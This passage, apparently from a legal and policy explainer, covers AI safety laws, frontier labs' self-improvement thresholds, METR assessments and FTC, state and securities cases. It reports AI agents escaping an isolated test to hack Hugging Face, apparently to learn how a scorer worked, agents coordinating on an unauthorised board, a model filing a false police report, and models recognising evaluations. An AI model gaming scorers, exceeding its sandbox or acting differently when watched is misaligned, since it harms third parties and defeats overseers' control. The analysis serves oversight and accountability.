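The spokesperson also said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The statement would be hard to attack because the spokesperson mentioned the substitute tests and the card explained their weakness, although some readers might think OpenAI had shown that the model lacked the ability. Altman's remark about the High category overstated OpenAI's certainty, but a court might not consider the difference material, since the company applied the High safeguards anyway.

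The charge that OpenAI did not follow its framework is more serious, because good faith is no defence to it. SB 53 does not specify how to read an unclear framework, so a court would have to decide. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, although a safety framework is not a contract. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes. If a developer could resolve every ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, the duty to comply would mean very little. But if the state fined developers for reasonable readings of their own rules, they would have a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 already requires developers to do little more than adopt a voluntary safety plan and be honest about it.

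### New York's rule on false statements

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois bill as measures centred on published safety frameworks. New York's rule on false statements was originally different from California's. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's, so the final rule may differ from that wording.

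Under the 2025 wording of its bill, New York would have had to prove that OpenAI knew its claim of compliance was false. In California, a developer that believes its own claim can still be liable if the belief was unreasonable. The New York bill expressly covered omissions, but it applied only to required documents and statements about them, so it might not have covered a general reassurance in an interview.

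### What California has done since

In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state has not announced any action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no court has ruled on either reading of the framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped.

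That allegation resembles the conduct SB 53 prohibits, because it concerns how a developer described managing a dangerous model. But Attorney General Bonta would first have to show that the statements were about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The law's penalty clause also allows only monetary penalties. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

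The investigation also shows that a regulator may learn little from a developer's own disclosures. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If Bonta's description is accurate, the state could not get a full list of the incidents OpenAI knew about, even with subpoena power.

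*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, also lists incident reporting among the law's weaknesses. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that in the year after the law passed, previously hypothetical risks were documented, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call the law a critical first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want a stronger system for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents.

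The level of detail matters to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because a framework that defined long-range autonomy and named a test for it would have left much less to argue about. Several of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices, as the report discloses. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

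### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to do so. The Hugging Face break-in had reportedly fallen outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

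OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition would not cover a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research, which is one of the dangers at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The proposal on internal security comes closer to covering that danger. Neither proposal would settle who interprets an ambiguous framework or who must prove that a model lacks autonomy.

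OpenAI had opposed the earlier bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's new account of that history "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. According to The Next Web, a Business Insider journalist took the more cynical view that OpenAI could advertise how well its unreleased models hack while also taking credit for restraint.

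According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Newsom asked a group of experts in September to examine whether an independent organisation should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. He also asked them to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face. SB 53 currently counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone.

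The experts' recommendations of 18 November include state baseline standards and a cut in the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. State standards could require safeguards against misalignment regardless of what a developer puts in its framework, and an independent verifier could have asked OpenAI for its evidence on autonomy before the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. Until legislators change SB 53, a developer decides what to promise in its framework and, unless the attorney general sues, whether it has kept that promise.

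## Public claims about automated AI research and the formal findings

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about an ability that OpenAI had no good test for. How much AI speeds up AI research is just as hard to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which also has a formal threshold for AI that improves AI, claimed that month to have built an "automated research intern".

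### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most here, AL3 and AL4. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

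For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run is slow. Claude leads if it investigates, writes a fix and tests it, and the researcher only checks the result. It collaborates if the researcher tells it which records to read and approves each change. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's measured work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, an AI system would identify a problem and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

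IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different degrees of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The ratings could overstate or understate Claude's role. They might overstate it, for example, if written records included every line of code Claude produced but omitted the conversation in which two researchers decided what it should work on.

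The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also makes the change in the work look more sudden than it was. A task that needed five instructions in February and one in August may have moved from AL3 to AL4, even if the researcher saved only an hour.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's threshold is based on how fast research progresses, not on how much of the work AI does. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI lets Anthropic make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

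Anthropic estimates its pace of progress using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If its best models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the pace has doubled. The doubling counts only if AI caused it, so one that came from buying more computers would not count.

The estimates rose during the autumn. The Opus 5.5 card gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

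### A quarter of the work

AI can take over a quarter of a company's research without coming close to doubling its pace, because the remaining work still takes time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 days without AI, in steps that must be done in order. Claude does 26 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, in 2.6 days. The other 74 days are unchanged, so the project takes 76.6 days and the speedup is 1.31 times. Even if Claude finished its part instantly, the project would still take 74 days, a speedup of 1.35 times.

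The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

The example is too pessimistic about Anthropic because it assumes that AI speeds up only the work it leads. AI also collaborated on roughly another 64% of the work in August. The table keeps the 26 days of AI-led work at ten times the old speed, leaves 10 days unchanged, and varies the speed of the other 64.

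| Speed of the collaborative work | Length of the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.6 days | 1.31 times |
| 1.2 times | 65.9 days | 1.52 times |
| 1.5 times | 55.3 days | 1.81 times |
| 2 times | 44.6 days | 2.24 times |

In this example, the project reaches a twofold speedup when collaborative work is about 1.7 times as fast as before. The result depends much more on those 64 days than on the headline figure of 26%, so that figure is a poor guide to whether Anthropic has met its threshold.

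The calculation treats the index's percentages as shares of working time, but Anthropic's groups of tasks may not add up that way. It also assumes that progress speeds up as much as the work does, but a training run that needs six weeks of computing time doesn't get shorter when Claude writes the code for it faster.

### Comparing Anthropic's September statements

The five questions for comparing two statements show how little the 26% figure and the Opus 5.5 finding have in common:

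1. **Version:** The index covers the versions of Claude that Anthropic's staff were using, while the card is about one new model.
2. **Safeguards:** Filters on the public versions have little bearing on either statement.
3. **Task:** The index rates the daily work of building models, while the threshold concerns how quickly the finished models improve.
4. **Bar:** Claude leads a task if it does most of it, however little time that saves. The threshold requires the whole company's progress to double in speed.
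5. **Date:** The index gives a snapshot for August, while a rate of progress can be measured only over many months.

Both statements can therefore be true.

Chief executive Dario Amodei made a broader claim in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. According to a Korean forum's summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, had begun across the industry. This was one of his two reasons for urging developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face.

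Five days later, Anthropic used the same term for the point at which a model builds its successor entirely on its own, and said it had not reached that point. Amodei seems to have meant a gradual process that has started, while the company meant the end of that process. If so, the two statements are consistent, but someone who read only the essay could think that Claude was already designing its successors.

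### What METR found

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

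METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training finished between July and October. Their inclusion matters to anyone checking Anthropic's claims from outside because, as thezvi points out, the public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

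The estimate has several weaknesses. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade, and might not extend to messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of this.

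METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that guess puts Anthropic just short of its threshold if the overall pace has doubled, because AI alone would have added 80% to the old pace, making progress 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to reach the threshold of two times with the same 80% share, the total speedup would have to be 2.25 times. That is well within METR's range, so the evidence is not enough to determine whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

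Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence less strictly. After comparing her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's decision in November

Anthropic made two apparently contradictory statements within two days. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the card is about one model, while the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

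The prospectus supports this reading. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This resembles a precautionary classification, except that Anthropic expected to meet the threshold instead of just being unable to rule it out.

The threshold is still an awkward fit for a system card because it concerns a company's pace of progress over time, and Anthropic's pace depends on several models, its staff and its computers. A card can report whether one model would be enough to double the pace, but the pace may have doubled even if that model would not be enough.

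### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI used "automated research intern" to mean a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It also reported that its agents had needed human help on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

If the agents attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 60, but need help with 33 of those, they complete only 27 on their own. "Intern" is a fair word for a system that needs this much supervision, but customers and investors can't learn from it how often a person has to step in.

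OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar. A model reaches High for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be new generations of models arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

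A system that needs help with most of the half-day and full-day tasks it completes is probably less useful than a mid-career engineer. OpenAI could therefore make the intern claim and rate GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement without contradicting itself. A High rating would also be compatible with the claim, because thousands of tireless interns might help researchers as much as giving each researcher one good engineer would.

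The intern claim and a rating of Astra also differ on most of the five questions. The claim is about a system for doing research, which may combine several models and tools, while a rating is about a particular model. Safeguards matter little, because OpenAI's own researchers need not use the public version. The claim counts completed tasks, including those done with human help, while the High threshold concerns how much more OpenAI's researchers get done. Even statements from the same month can refer to different periods, because the framework compares current research with research in 2024. Any rating also needs to be tied to a specific release, because OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 with its own model card, as thezvi mentions in *AI #196*.

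Strong results on long tasks do not show that a model can run a research programme. This is consistent with METR's judgement in June that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical.

### Whether the public claims overstate

Critics of the public claims can point to the word "leads", because in ordinary English a person who leads a project decides what it is for. But at AL4, a human still sets the task and supervises the work. Some press coverage strengthened the impression of independence. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that the Claude chatbot "drives" more than a quarter of the work. That goes a little further than Anthropic did, but it is a natural reading of "leads".

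Claims about individual productivity can be even more misleading. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's estimate for the company was a factor of 2.

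Anthropic's warnings can also serve as advertising. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares them with AI companies' warnings since 2019 that their products were dangerously powerful. Its criticism is about a training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Outsiders cannot verify the delay because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. They cannot verify the 26% figure either, because nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the rating.

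The general claim is difficult to dismiss as advertising because METR reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. On this point, Anthropic's formal report was more reassuring than its internal evidence justified, which a reader checking only for exaggeration would have missed.

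In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. The index's precise figure of 26% can make the effect seem easier to measure than it is.

### Whether the threshold is too high

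The August report suggests the opposite objection, that a twofold threshold registers important changes too late. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. In particular, it wrote that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

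In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had. If METR's suspicion is right, the models crossed the threshold almost four months before Anthropic announced it.

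Part of this delay is hard to avoid. A developer needs several months of results to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model, and during those months it keeps training new models. If the threshold also requires that AI caused the faster trend, the delay is longer, because the developer has to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff or a research breakthrough.

Anthropic has good reasons not to set the threshold much lower. A speedup of 1.2 times would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and METR's range started at 1.3. Anthropic also showed in November that it can declare the threshold met based on forecasts, before it has conclusive results. But this lets the company decide when to make that declaration. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that because Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, the policy ultimately rests on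 trust.

An intermediate level would make the timing less important. Anthropic could notify the public and commission an outside review when its estimate reaches 1.5 times, and reserve the heavier security measures for a doubling. Based on the estimate in the Opus 5.5 card, it would have given that notice in September, seven weeks before it told investors it had met the twofold threshold.

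## Consumer protection and securities law

Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Securities law applies to that prospectus as it does to any other company's, and consumer protection law is equally general. Both are used to compare a company's statements with what it knows or can support, not to classify models, so they cover many public claims that California's ban on misleading statements and the EU's fines do not.

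| Law | Who usually sues | Must the company know the statement is misleading? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency | No | An order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general | Usually not | Orders, refunds and fines |
| Securities Act, for documents that register new shares | Investors who bought the shares | No | Damages |
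| Antifraud rule of the Securities Exchange Act, for statements connected with trading in securities | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator | Yes, or it must have been reckless | Damages and fines |

### What makes a statement deceptive

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC has to show that a company made a representation or omission that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived.

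An omission is deceptive if it makes the rest of the message misleading. If Tamarisk, the fictional company, advertises that "independent experts tested our model for hacking risks" but leaves out that the experts advised against releasing it, the advertisement is deceptive even though everything it says is true.

How a reasonable consumer would understand a claim depends on the audience. Security researchers who read a system card will notice a phrase like "with safeguards enabled", while a parent who sees an advertisement for a homework helper probably won't. The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives, so a footnote is seldom enough to correct a misleading headline. The agency generally ignores vague boasts that nobody would take as fact, such as "the most exciting AI ever made".

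The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. But its penalties for a first offence are weak, because it can normally obtain only an order against the company. If the company breaches that order, it faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

### Evidence before the claim

A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC therefore requires the company to have evidence before it makes the claim, and a company that doesn't has broken the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

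The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company that mentions a particular level of proof, for example by saying "laboratory tests show", must have that proof.

The FTC has applied this rule to AI products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was right only 53% of the time on general writing, because the developer had trained it on academic text. A frontier developer would make a similar mistake if it tested a model on one kind of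 task and advertised the result as if it applied to all of them.

### A capability claim and a safety claim

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The FTC has not publicly challenged this capability claim.

OpenAI had good evidence for both numbers. But a table implies that the figures in a row are comparable, and OpenAI had no basis for that, since Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness only in a footnote. The Next Web didn't mention the harness at launch, which is some evidence that a reasonable reader could miss the footnote. The FTC would have the most trouble with materiality, because it would have to argue that a customer who chose Astra over its predecessor because of a 92-point gap might have chosen differently if the gap were 55 points.

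Safety claims are harder to support because "safe" can mean many things. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. Most customers would take the phrase to mean that the model is less likely to do harm when they use it. Anthropic would need a reasonable basis for that broader meaning too, so its tests would have to resemble ordinary use.

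Suppose Tamarisk advertises that its model "refuses 99% of dangerous requests" because it refused 99 out of 100 in a test. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is about 95% to 99.8%, so the model might fail to refuse five times as many requests as the advertisement implies. The choice of requests is a bigger problem. If all 100 were blunt, single questions, the result is a poor guide to how the model responds when somebody spends an hour rephrasing a request, and experts would be unlikely to consider it adequate support for a claim about dangerous requests in general.

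### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The models' agents found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), citing California's complaint, reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents.

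METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. It concluded that they attacked another company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In a sense they were trying to do well on the task, but no one had told them to break into the company.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. The break-in matters to deception law because of what OpenAI had told people about its testing before July, not because the break-in was itself deceptive. If the company had promised constant oversight, as California alleges, the week it took to recognise its own agents' work is evidence that it did not provide that oversight.

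Anthropic's models also got into real outside systems during tests. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) lists two later disclosures: one model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July, and agents tried to fill in visa forms on a State Department website. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also had unexpected contact with the SEC and Census Bureau websites, though the company said they saw only public information.

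### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House the day before the confirmation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

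On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also requested marketing material.

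The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is interested in deception as well as poor security. With both sets of documents, its lawyers could check whether a launch claim was substantiated by comparing it with the test results the company had on that day. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes misleading claims about safety or capabilities as one subject of the investigation, but the account is second-hand, and the FTC has not described its legal theory.

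A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation also involves METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. A source told Axios that the FTC would send demands to outside organisations later. METR's records could show what the companies knew and when, and a request for them would not imply that METR had done anything wrong.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. As of early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae. The FTC has not announced finding a violation.

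A deception case based on the break-in would be harder to make because the main victim was Hugging Face, not a customer who had relied on OpenAI's assurances. The FTC would have to show that the assurances mattered to OpenAI's customers. They might well have mattered to a business deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its network, but probably less to someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes.

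The FTC can also pursue "unfair" practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. An unfairness case does not require a misleading statement, and the FTC has brought such cases against companies with careless data security. Chairman Andrew Ferguson seems drawn to this approach. He said in September that companies should be held responsible for the harm their systems cause, and that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. METR's findings only partly support him, since the agents were working on an assigned test but used methods nobody had told them to use.

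### The lawsuits by eight states

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in state courts under their states' consumer protection laws. Most of the allegations are about ChatGPT's effect on teenagers and vulnerable adults, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm and emotional dependence.

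Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Field (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, reports that they allege it did so knowingly. OpenAI publishes long accounts of its tests for biological weapons and hacking, but those tests have little to do with whether a chatbot deepens a lonely teenager's delusions. A general statement that ChatGPT is "thoroughly tested" could therefore be true for weapons and hacking but false for delusions. The states' case will be stronger if they can point to specific statements about the harms they describe.

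They also have to match each statement to the version of the product available when it was made. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

The states suing OpenAI want remedies that go beyond the usual ones for false advertising. They are asking for penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. A court that found OpenAI's advertising misleading would normally order the company to correct it, but would need a different justification to stop research.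 OpenAI says it has introduced age-specific protections and will keep improving them.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Such warnings would be strong evidence if they contradicted a specific public claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint also quotes OpenAI's stated mission to benefit humanity, but this is an aspiration that no test result could prove false.

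California's suit of 16 November is more directly about frontier testing. The state alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and security, and it seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than the $1 million maximum in SB 53, but consumer cases can involve many violations. If a court counted every Californian who received a misleading email as a separate violation, 100,000 recipients would mean up to $250 million per defendant. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

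### What a company must tell investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, including a prospectus that describes the business and its risks. If the registration statement contains a material misstatement when it takes effect, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, investors can sue the company even if the error was innocent. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important given everything else that is known.

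The damages can be very large. An investor who paid $100 in the offering for a share now worth $70 can claim $30, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. If the company sold a hundred million shares in the offering, the claims could reach $3 billion.

Several rules matter especially to AI developers:

- An honest opinion can mislead. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a company may be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. "We believe our models pose a low risk" is an opinion of this kind.
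- A warning that something "could" happen can mislead if it already has.
- American law shields many forecasts from investors' lawsuits, but not those in an initial public offering. This matters for Anthropic's finding on automated research, which rested partly on what the company expected from future models.

The antifraud rule also covers statements outside the prospectus. Once shares are trading, investors can sue over a launch post or system card they relied on, but they have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. The rule also applies to private companies that raise money.

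The SEC's early cases about AI claims were simpler. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, had misleadingly claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. A few months later it sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up that had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but according to the SEC, human workers completed nearly all of them.

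In each case, the technology did much less than the company said. Frontier models are clearly very capable, so a case about one would probably depend on test conditions, or on risks the company knew about and played down. Either would be harder to prove than the fact that people were doing work the company attributed to software.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its system cards

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October, with the listing reportedly scheduled for 16 November, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The registration statement is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages are about risks. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

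A warning in a prospectus protects the company from lawsuits, so Anthropic has reason to list everything that might go wrong. In a system card, it has to explain why it considers a particular model acceptable to release. The prospectus and the system cards can therefore sound quite different without contradicting each other, and they differ most on three subjects.

**Dangerous capabilities.** According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify capabilities that should be restricted, and that some may come to light only after release. In its system cards, it placed Mythos 5.1 and, in November, Mythos 5.2 below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the later finding but complains that Anthropic did not explain what result would have changed it. In one exercise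 with Mythos 5.2, no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A company can sensibly report that result and still warn that its tests might miss something.

**Tests that the model recognises.** Anthropic wrote in a September draft of the prospectus that "potential model awareness" of its tests significantly limits its ability to judge safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The card for Mythos 5.2 shows that this awareness does occur. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to check whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a choice. It found signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

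*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) identifies a serious gap in the figure. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the safety results make it look safer than it is. An investor who read only the word "potential" might also underestimate how common the problem is, although the figure was public before the planned listing.

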